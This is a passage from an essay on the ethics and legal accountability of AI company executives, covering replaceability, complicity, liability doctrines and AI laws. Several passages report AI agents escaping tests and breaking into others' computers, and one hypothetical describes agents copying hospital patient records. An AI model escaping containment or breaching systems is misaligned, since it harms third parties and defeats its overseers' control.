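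Two years later, in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse. He also judged actions by their results, so he couldn't simply dismiss it. He noted that it would justify almost anything, since somebody will always agree to be a hired killer. But he accepted that an act which truly makes no difference isn't wrong, as Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains. His main criticism was that people claim far too easily that their acts make no difference.

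In one of Glover's examples, a hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one villager's plate of a hundred beans. A week later the bandits return with moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Nobody can notice one missing bean, so each bandit claims that he has harmed no one, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit had done a hundredth of the total harm, or one lunch's worth. In the same way, thousands of engineers can bring a dangerous model forward by years, even though each engineer's contribution may be too small for anyone to notice.

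Glover also considered less obvious effects of taking the job. It would keep George from doing something useful elsewhere. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly lower the reputation of weapons research among other chemists, and he can criticise it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects are small for an unknown chemist, but Glover thought they could be very large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. An AI executive is much closer to Russell than to George. If Amodei or Demis Hassabis resigned and explained why, governments would notice. While they stay, people may reasonably infer that the work can't be too reckless.

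Even George's case is complicated, because the man he displaces will go somewhere else. Todd (2012), in *The Replaceability Issue in the Ethics of Career Choice*, argued that one has to follow the whole chain of replacements. If George takes the job and the zealous chemist joins another weapons laboratory, the world has gained a weapons researcher. A careful engineer who joins one AI company may likewise displace a less careful one, who then joins a competitor.

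MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, defended the argument within limits. He imagined Sophie, who works for an oil and chemicals company so that she can give away much of her salary. If another engineer would have done the same work, her job makes nobody worse off, and the people who receive her donations are better off. He didn't extend this to jobs such as contract killing. If a worker would do as much harm as their replacement, but to different people, he required that the worker not intend the harm and that the good greatly outweigh it.

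His real-life example was Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than a replacement would have. A careful AI developer can't do the same, because it has to build powerful models well enough to stay at the frontier. A founder is also less entitled to the replaceability argument than Schindler or George, because he creates a company that might not otherwise have existed.

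### Integrity and complicity

Williams thought George's decision was about more than its results. He held that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If George refuses and the other man develops a weapon, that responsibility falls on the other man. George's opposition to such weapons is also part of who he is, and Williams argued that George would lose his integrity if he treated it as merely an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's interests.

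Williams's second example is harder. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should do it, but denied that this was obvious. He added that if Jim refused and the captain said he had been left with no alternative, the captain would be lying, "like most who use that phrase". AI executives who say that their rivals leave them no choice are in much the same position as the captain, because they do have other choices, though expensive ones.

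Glover replied that when people refuse to take part in something they think is wrong, others often suffer for it. He thought we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still believe that refusing was wrong. MacAskill argued that integrity may even require taking a distasteful job, and pointed to Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm he hated in order to support Karl Marx. Integrity may be reason enough for George to refuse. It is a weaker reason for someone with good grounds to believe that refusing would put everyone in greater danger.

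Complicity is a different objection, which doesn't depend on how the person feels about the work. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discussed the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which hundreds of aircraft took part and no single crew made much difference. He argued that each crew member was still accountable for what the crews did together, because each intentionally took part. By this standard, an executive who joins a reckless race can't excuse himself by showing that it would have been just as reckless without him.

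Unlike the bomber crews, who shared the aim of destroying the city, AI developers have no shared aim of causing a catastrophe. They are more like drivers racing each other on a public road. None of the drivers means to hit anyone, but if a bystander dies, we don't blame only the driver who hit him.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

The bystander could also complain that nobody asked him. Saunders thinks no one should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. He suggests even a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction is probably too high. He would also want the expected benefits to be perhaps ten times the expected harms, to leave room for errors in the estimates.

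The usual reply is that every large technology imposes some risk. Aircraft occasionally crash into houses, and cars kill more than a million people a year. If everyone who might be harmed had a veto, nobody could build anything. Delay also harms people without their consent, such as those who die of a disease that AI could have helped to cure.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to a fair system that works to the advantage of the person exposed. Driving roughly meets this condition, since most people who face the danger also benefit from roads, the law sets limits, and victims can claim compensation. Advanced AI might benefit nearly everyone, but its owners would gain far more than most, and nobody could compensate the victims of extinction.

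The size of the risk also matters. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year as the most an industrial hazard may impose on a member of the public. A 10 per cent chance of being killed within 20 years is about 1 in 200 each year, or 50 times that limit. The probabilities that AI executives have given in public also cover lesser disasters, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

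A careful developer could answer that he is reducing the risk, not imposing it. MacAskill argues similarly that the world's worst-off people, if they understood the situation, would all want Sophie to take the job. By the same reasoning, everyone on earth should welcome a founder who cuts the risk from 20 to 17.5 per cent.

That is a good answer if his numbers are right. But he worked them out himself, and he will become rich and powerful if people accept them. The public could reasonably want a careful developer to exist and still refuse to let him alone decide whether he is one. Saunders therefore asks people making such decisions to seek the widest legitimate authority they can, and at least to involve people who have no money or power at stake. A legislature can set limits on models, as legislatures do for cars, even though nobody can consult eight billion people about each one. A founder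 who says he acts for the public weakens his case if he then lobbies against public oversight.

### Ambition, money and admiration

Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its work on AI might bias its picture of the future. In *Anthropic*, a note on the company's *Core views*, Matuschak complained that the company had said nothing about incentives. He thought its founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to speed up, and that Anthropic needed to explain at length why they would resist those incentives.

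The money has since become much harder to ignore. Amodei has described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap", according to Quartz. He has written that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge should weaken the financial motive, although the remaining fifth is still a fortune, but it doesn't reduce ambition or the wish for admiration. A leader known for caution is admired for both his scruples and his success, and he would lose much of that admiration if he concluded that his company was doing more harm than good.

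Self-serving reasoning doesn't require dishonesty. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate over a road accident, one as the injured plaintiff and the other as the defendant. Both read the same documents, and both could earn money by correctly guessing what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs still guessed much higher than defendants. Among pairs who knew their roles before reading the documents, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who learned their roles only afterwards.

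The bias therefore seems to arise mostly while people are taking in the evidence. This is worrying for AI, because a chief executive knows which result he would prefer before he reads any safety test. But in a later experiment, far fewer pairs failed to settle when the researchers asked people to list the weaknesses in their own case. This suggests that making people argue against themselves helps.

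Nielsen found that people who feared AI and worked on it anyway sometimes gave reasons that seemed sincerely thought out, but all too often their reasons seemed self-serving or self-deceiving. The belief that AI is inevitable can be a reason of the second kind. In January 2026, Axios reported that Amodei had called the period ahead "both turbulent and inevitable", but by September he was proposing limits on the speed of development. These views are compatible only if the arrival of powerful AI is inevitable but its timing isn't, in which case inevitability can't justify building it faster.

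Saunders describes this kind of reasoning inside OpenAI. The first draft of the company's safety framework did not rule out releasing a model with the highest danger rating, "Critical". When employees raised this, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether they couldn't imagine a situation where they would want to release one. Anyone can imagine such a situation, and the company's leaders would decide whether it had arisen. Saunders and others won a commitment not to release such a model unless OpenAI first reduced the danger. OpenAI has since rewritten the framework and released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating, with safeguards the company judged sufficient.

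MacAskill warns that people who take morally doubtful jobs may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that they announce their intentions publicly, so that abandoning them would be deeply embarrassing. Anthropic made a public promise of this kind when it pledged to pause, but the prospect of embarrassment evidently didn't stop it from dropping the pledge.

### Saunders's tests for people in a race

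Saunders wanted rules that would still work if the person following them were mistaken, biased or misled. He thinks people are racing whenever they defend an otherwise harmful act by saying that the world is better off if they win than if their rival does.

Such a person should keep checking how close the race is, which the scientists who feared a German bomb failed to do. Saunders adds that a rival may be close behind only because he copies the leader. If so, he won't necessarily overtake when the leader slows down, because he will have less to copy. American developers who cite China as a reason to build should also have up-to-date facts about its data centres, rather than rough guesses about what it might build.

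Saunders also asks how much worse it would be if the rival won. He thinks that some Western companies would be more responsible than others, but that the difference is uncertain and could change. He wants people to make a serious attempt at alternatives such as negotiation, even if they expect to fail, because talking has little downside compared with racing. Amodei deserves some credit for proposing industry-wide limits, though he did so publicly only when Anthropic was already ahead.

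The remaining tests concern power. Saunders advises people not to hand power to anyone whom others cannot hold to account, and to watch for signs that they themselves can no longer keep to their principles. If leaders hide important information from them, or nobody corrects bad decisions, he thinks the safest course is usually to leave. When he left OpenAI, he found that departing employees could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI began to drop these terms only after they became public. The chief of intelligence at Los Alamos had imposed a similar silence on Joseph Rotblat in 1944. Both restrictions made it harder for remaining staff to learn why a colleague had left.

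These warning signs are more useful to employees than to chief executives. Nobody isolates a chief executive from power, and he may be the person whom others can't hold to account. A better test for him is whether he has given anyone else the ability to stop him. Even then, words such as "close" and "seriously" are vague enough to let him pass his own test, so Saunders is right to want independent people to review the answers.

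### What would count as a condition for stopping?

Saunders asks people in a race to write down when and how they would stop. An AI company, which he doesn't expect to shut down, could stop making its models more capable and concentrate on products and on making existing models more reliable.

OpenAI wrote a condition of this kind into its charter in 2018. The charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Saunders thought the clause mostly unrealistic. OpenAI would have to judge that a competitor was careful enough and close enough, and it has never announced such a judgment.

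In its *Core views*, Anthropic said that developers should halt progress if the evidence suggested that nobody could make advanced AI safe in time. But it warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems existed. A developer therefore can't rely on recognising the danger in time to stop. Anthropic also committed to assuming that it might be in the worst case until it had enough evidence to the contrary. Applying this strictly would have meant getting good evidence of safety before training each stronger model, instead of waiting for evidence of danger.

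A real condition would name an event that outsiders could observe and that has a fair chance of happening. For example, a company might promise that if one of its models escaped from a test and attacked someone else's computers, the company would train nothing more capable for six months and restart only with an outside body's consent. When OpenAI's models did escape in July 2026, the company decided for itself how long to pause. If it had made such a promise beforehand, everyone could have seen whether the company kept its word.

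The condition could make some allowance for rivals without becoming an excuse. A developer might agree to stop unless independent evaluators reported that a less careful company was within a few months of overtaking it. To keep building, it would then need evidence of a race, not just a belief in one. The people bound by the promise should also be unable to cancel it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's pledge to pause failed because it could be cancelled in this way. The company also has to be able to afford to stop. A developer that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing may be unable to stop, even if it has promised in writing to do so.

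A founder may also be justified in entering a field but not in continuing at the same speed. When Anthropic was small and well behind, it probably did little to speed up the race. By 2026 it was among the leaders, so its decisions affected the pace much more. Closing it might not lower the risk, since rivals would hire its staff and buy its computing power. But it could slow down without closing, and the case for entering in 2021 doesn't justify continuing as fast as it can.

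## Can rules make executives answerable whatever their character?

The chief executive who made Anthropic's pledge to pause was still in charge when the company dropped it. Freese (2026) argues in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character* that nobody should need the head of an AI company to be unusually wise or restrained. She points out that we don't rely on chief executives' personal feelings about salmonella to keep food safe. A cautious leader can leave, change his mind or face new demands from investors, so she wants safeguards that would still work in any of these cases.

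Leaders can also leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Brian Krzanich resigned as Intel's chief executive in June 2018 after an investigation confirmed that he had had a consensual relationship with an employee, which violated a company policy that applied to all managers.

### The case for leaving it to the companies

Several executives think companies can police themselves. At a San Francisco conference in September 2026, Sam Altman promised that "we will get it right" and that companies would slow down or stop if safety fell behind, according to LBC's *'You can trust us', Open AI boss Sam Altman insists*. He did not say how outsiders could tell when safety had fallen behind.

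Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports a more careful argument from Huang. He rejects the excuse that competition or the public forces executives to launch products they think are unsafe, because they are free not to. He thinks a company that really cannot contain its experiments should close, and he mentioned that it could face civil and even criminal liability. He wants officials to apply existing laws before they write new ones.

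Mark Zuckerberg relies on customers and lawsuits to keep AI companies in check. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his argument that nobody will want an AI agent that doesn't do what they ask. That is a good reason to expect products that do what customers ask, but Hugging Face was not a customer of the agents that broke into it. For harm to outsiders, Zuckerberg's argument depends on his other claim, that companies would face "significant" liability. He made that claim weeks after Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. Meta did not admit wrongdoing. The maximum payment is only slightly more than Meta's average monthly revenue in 2025, and the settlement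 came many years after the products.

Liability also works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose an accident would do $20 trillion of harm, and a company worth $2 trillion could remove a 1 per cent chance of it by spending $50 billion. The precaution would save the public an expected $200 billion. But it would reduce the company's expected liability by at most $20 billion, so a company that considered only its liability would not spend the money. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

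A chief executive usually risks even less than his company does. Tsetis (2026), in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, complains that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone while risking nothing of their own. He has invested in Anthropic and xAI, so he could lose money if the rules are too harsh. He used to run a hair growth supplement company and was personally liable for the safety of its products. He recalls that this kept him awake at night and made him worry about dangers that weren't on any checklist. One founder's memory is weak evidence, but the law he was worried about is quite strict.

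### Guilty without knowing

American food and drug law can make an executive a criminal for something he didn't know about. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court considered the case of Joseph Dotterweich, president of a small drug company in Buffalo that had shipped mislabelled and substandard medicines. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that customers can't protect themselves from bad medicine, so the burden should fall on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

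The court explained the rule more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in one warehouse in 1970 and in another the next year, and they wrote to him about both. Park replied that he had given the job to subordinates he trusted, but he was convicted and fined $250. The court held that an executive is guilty if his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and he failed to do so. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

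Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, executives can be convicted for violations they had the authority to prevent, even if they did not know about them. Courts have occasionally used it to send people to prison. In 2010, Jack and Peter DeCoster's egg business caused a salmonella outbreak that made at least 1,900 people ill. Prosecutors accepted that neither man had known the eggs were contaminated, but each was sentenced to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Freese says the food industry does not depend on its executives' feelings about salmonella, and the possibility of prison is one reason.

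If only executives who knew of a danger are liable, a clever one will arrange not to know. Under the *Park* doctrine, ignorance doesn't help him, so he has a reason to want bad news early. But the doctrine can punish people who did nothing most of us would call wrong, which is why four judges dissented in 1943. Courts also apply it only where a statute allows, mainly in food, drug and environmental law, and no American AI law contains it.

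Prosecutors would otherwise have to rely on ordinary criminal law, which usually requires intent or knowledge. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, argues that officials can already charge chief executives who release dangerous products. The law professor Ryan Calo is less confident. In The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, he says it may be hard to prove that a company intended the harm or could have foreseen behaviour no model had shown before, which could leave "victims without perpetrators".

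Foresight should be easier to prove after 2026, because every developer now knows that agents can escape from tests. Several senators from both parties want to go further and create civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Congress had not passed such a law by December.

### What directors and officers owe their company

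Delaware law applies to OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, because all three are incorporated there. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a Delaware judge held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting serious problems to them. Directors break this duty if they set up no such system, or if they consciously ignore the problems reported to them. Carelessness isn't enough, and the judge said such a claim was possibly the hardest in company law to win.

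Shareholders have had more success suing directors since 2019, when Delaware's Supreme Court let them sue the board of an ice cream maker whose products had killed three people. The court asked whether the board had made any effort to oversee food safety, the risk most central to the business.

In September 2021 a Delaware judge applied this reasoning to Boeing after the two 737 MAX crashes. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and had no system for hearing about it from staff. The judge ruled that the directors could be liable if this was true. The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, not to the families of the dead. Boeing also agreed to appoint a director with experience of aviation safety.

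A January 2023 ruling in a case about McDonald's extended the duty from directors to officers, meaning senior managers. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that an officer must watch for problems in his own area and report them upward, and that a chief executive's area is the whole company. But the judge dismissed the case a few weeks later, because the directors had not acted in bad faith and so could decide whether the company should sue the head of human resources.

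Zuckerberg, one of the five heads of frontier AI developers, has already faced a claim of this type. Shareholders accused him and other past and present directors of failing to make Facebook keep a privacy promise to the FTC. The trial began in July 2025, and the defendants settled for $190 million on the second day, before Zuckerberg had to testify.

These duties protect the company, and only shareholders can enforce them, so a bystander injured by an AI system can't sue under them. Leaders can also choose where to incorporate. Elon Musk moved SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to Texas in 2024, and the next year Texas began to let many companies block such suits by anyone with less than 3 per cent of the shares. Still, the duty of oversight is useful because a director who reads a warning about escaped agents and ignores it can't plead ignorance.

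### Named managers in British banks

Britain tried a more direct approach after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming that they didn't know what their banks were doing or that decisions had been made collectively. This resembles what Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands.

Since 2016, a bank must give its regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and a map showing that these responsibilities cover every important task. The regulators must approve each manager, partly on the basis of their honesty. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators look up who was in charge of that area and can fine or ban that person for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The original plan required managers to prove that they had taken such steps, but the government announced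 in October 2015 that it was dropping this requirement, so the regulators must prove that the manager didn't take them. A separate criminal offence, for which nobody has been prosecuted, covers reckless decisions that make a bank fail and carries up to seven years in prison.

In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the regulators, published a survey in which about 95 per cent of firms reported that the regime had improved individual behaviour. But the firms were answering their own supervisor. The regime also arrived alongside stricter rules on capital and pay, so it is hard to tell what it did by itself.

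Regulators have imposed few penalties under the regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 because he had tried to find out who wrote an anonymous letter criticising one of his appointments. He kept his job. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, formerly the chief information officer of TSB, about £82,000 over a botched move to a new computer system that locked customers out of their accounts. Abarca had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready without checking it properly. An AI executive could make much the same mistake by accepting, without proper checks, an assurance that a test environment is sealed.

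### What the AI laws demand, and from whom

None of the main AI rules in force or enacted by December 2026 penalises a named executive.

| Rule | Status | Main duties | Who pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, on the most capable general models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | The company: up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
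| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The company: up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's; report incidents within 72 hours | The company: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
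| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Similar to California's, with outside audits | The company |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside audits, a board committee | Nobody |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. With annual sales of $65 billion, Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes. The maximum European fine would be almost $2 billion, or 11 days' sales, and a chief executive would at least have to explain that loss to the board.

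A few of the rules still affect individuals indirectly. A code of practice accompanying the European law asks companies to decide who is responsible for each part of managing serious risks, including at board level. That resembles the British banks' statements of responsibilities, except that no regulator fines the people named. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused.

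California requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous channel for complaints, and to pass those complaints to officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a complaint accuses an officer or director, the company need not show it to that person. The quarterly reporting creates a written record of what the leaders heard, which shareholders could use in a suit over the duty of oversight.

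California came closer to naming someone in 2024. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required a company's chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement that the company was complying. Lawmakers had already removed the threat of prosecution for perjury from the bill. American executives do face prison for knowingly signing false financial reports, under a law Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Dario Amodei therefore faces more personal risk when he signs Anthropic's accounts than he does over the company's safety claims.

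The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the four layers of the White House accord. Companies monitor their models for dangerous abilities, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee makes sure the problems get fixed. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It also doesn't specify who the auditors should be or what they should test. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the accord doesn't seem to apply to the rest of the industry.

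The accord could still matter in court. A board that has promised a safety committee will find it harder to explain why it never created one. The FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deception, and it sometimes acts against individuals. After the alcohol delivery company Drizly exposed the data of about 2.5 million people, the FTC's 2023 order covered the company's chief executive by name. Unlike a fine on the company, the order still applies to him if he changes jobs. For ten years, he must set up a proper security programme at any other business he runs that holds data on more than 25,000 people.

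Congress may weaken or strengthen the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). By the end of November, no federal statute had overridden the state laws.

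### A concealed incident

These rules are easier to understand when applied to an imaginary case. In March 2027 a developer's agents escape from a test and copy patient records from a hospital. Nobody is hurt. The head of security tells the chief executive, who is about to raise money from investors. He asks her to record the test as a success, and neither of them tells the board.

California's law, SB 53, may not require a report. A critical incident under the law generally involves death or injury, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. The company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the agents only found a gap in the test environment, the company's lawyers could argue that it had nothing to report. New York's law follows California's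 closely, so the same argument would probably work there. If the incident did count, the company would owe a fine of up to $1 million in each state.

The European rules fit the case better, because their definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and patients have a right to privacy. But the rules apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the lawyers could argue that an unreleased test model was never on it. Under the accord, the internal team, auditor and board committee should all have heard about the escape. The chief executive has broken a promise by keeping it from them, but the accord sets no penalty for doing so.

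Under Delaware law he is in more trouble, because he hid a serious warning from his board. The head of security is too, because an officer in that position had a duty to report it upward. The directors are probably safe if they had a working system and these two deliberately bypassed it. But after the break-ins of 2026, a board that had no way to hear about escaped agents would have a poor defence. Either way, shareholders would have to find out about the incident and decide to sue.

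Criminal law becomes a real threat to executives once they lie to an investigator or an investor. Hackers stole the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers in 2016, while the FTC was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Uber's head of security, Joe Sullivan, paid the hackers $100,000, had them sign agreements to keep quiet, and did not tell the FTC. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the investigation and concealing a crime, and he got three years' probation. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, had known about the payment, but prosecutors never charged him.

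The FTC is investigating several AI companies and is expected to make executives testify, according to Baker Botts. If it asks about escapes, the head of security in the imaginary case would be in much the same position as Sullivan was, and may be in more danger than the man who gave her the order.

A chief executive who hid an escape would be in most legal danger if he deceived investors about it. Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, went to prison for deceiving investors about a technology that didn't work, though the same jury acquitted her of defrauding patients. The chief executive could likewise go to prison for hiding the escape from people he sold shares to, even if no law punished him for the escape itself.

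So under the present rules he has more to fear from lying about the test than from running it carelessly. He would also be safer if the head of security had never told him. Under a doctrine like *Park*'s, his ignorance would not protect him, because he had the authority to prevent the escape. Under a regime like Britain's, a regulator could look up who was responsible for containing the agents and ask what steps that person had taken.

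### What the rules leave to character

A case can begin only if somebody reports the incident. California gives a company 15 days to report it after discovering it, but nobody outside can see when the discovery happens. Even Britain's regime, the strictest of these about naming the people responsible, relies heavily on firms to tell regulators what went wrong. Whistleblower protection helps by letting the head of security go to the state without losing her job. But she may be one of only two people who know about the incident, and she still has to be willing to report it.

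Somebody also has to interpret the rules. Lawmakers can't list every way an AI model might go wrong, so they have to use words such as "materially" and "reasonable steps." Two executives may both be obeying the law even though one, wanting to learn the truth, asks whether an incident shows that his controls are failing and the other asks his lawyers for the narrowest reading of the statute.

The law also lags behind events. Most of the break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so SB 53, written the year before, may not have required companies to report them. No law required OpenAI or Anthropic to pause training that summer, so a leader who did only what the law demanded would have continued. The companies may have paused because they feared lawsuits or regulators, but their executives decided what to stop and for how long.

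Some people want ethics to concentrate on character because the ethical principles that companies publish have failed. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) cites research in which such principles had no significant effect on software developers' decisions, and other research in which professors of ethics behaved no better than their colleagues. Knowing what is right evidently isn't enough, so he wants organisations to cultivate people who are disposed to do it.

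Hagendorff asked, for each principle that recurs in AI ethics guidelines, which trait would lead a person to satisfy it without being told. An honest person, for example, would be open about mistakes and would not hide technical faults. He identified four basic virtues, which are justice, honesty, responsibility and care. Responsibility matters especially in large organisations, where people can easily feel that the outcome is nobody's fault. He added two further virtues, prudence and fortitude, to help people resist the biases and pressures that stop them from acting on the first four.

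Hagendorff's method shows which virtues would be useful if people had them, but not that companies can produce them, or that a workforce trained in virtue would do better than one trained in principles. He accepts that an organisation's structure matters as well as the dispositions of its staff. A situationist such as John Doris would expect the structure to affect conduct more than the dispositions do.

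The greatest difficulty is that outsiders can't verify a leader's virtues. They see only a reputation, and a dishonest leader has every reason to acquire a good one. Hagendorff mentions that people trust those with a reputation for virtue and forgive their mistakes more quickly. He counts this as a benefit, but the same reputation can also protect a leader who doesn't deserve it.

Official tests of character have a mixed record. British regulators approved Staley as fit to run Barclays in 2015, and within about a year he was trying to identify the author of the anonymous letter. Regulators can use these tests to exclude people with a known history of fraud, but not to predict how someone will treat an employee who embarrasses him. Officials can also misuse the tests against people they dislike. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman disliked Robert Oppenheimer, cited his character to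 remove him as an adviser.

Rules also depend on the character of the people who enforce them. The economist Dean Baker wants prosecutors to treat AI executives like drunk drivers, who are guilty because they took the risk. But Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, doubts that the current Justice Department would do this in the public interest, and thinks it might threaten a prosecution to extract money for Trump. He takes some comfort that other people can enforce the law. State attorneys general, shareholders and injured companies can go to court without the department's permission, so an executive who has won over one official still has to worry about the others.
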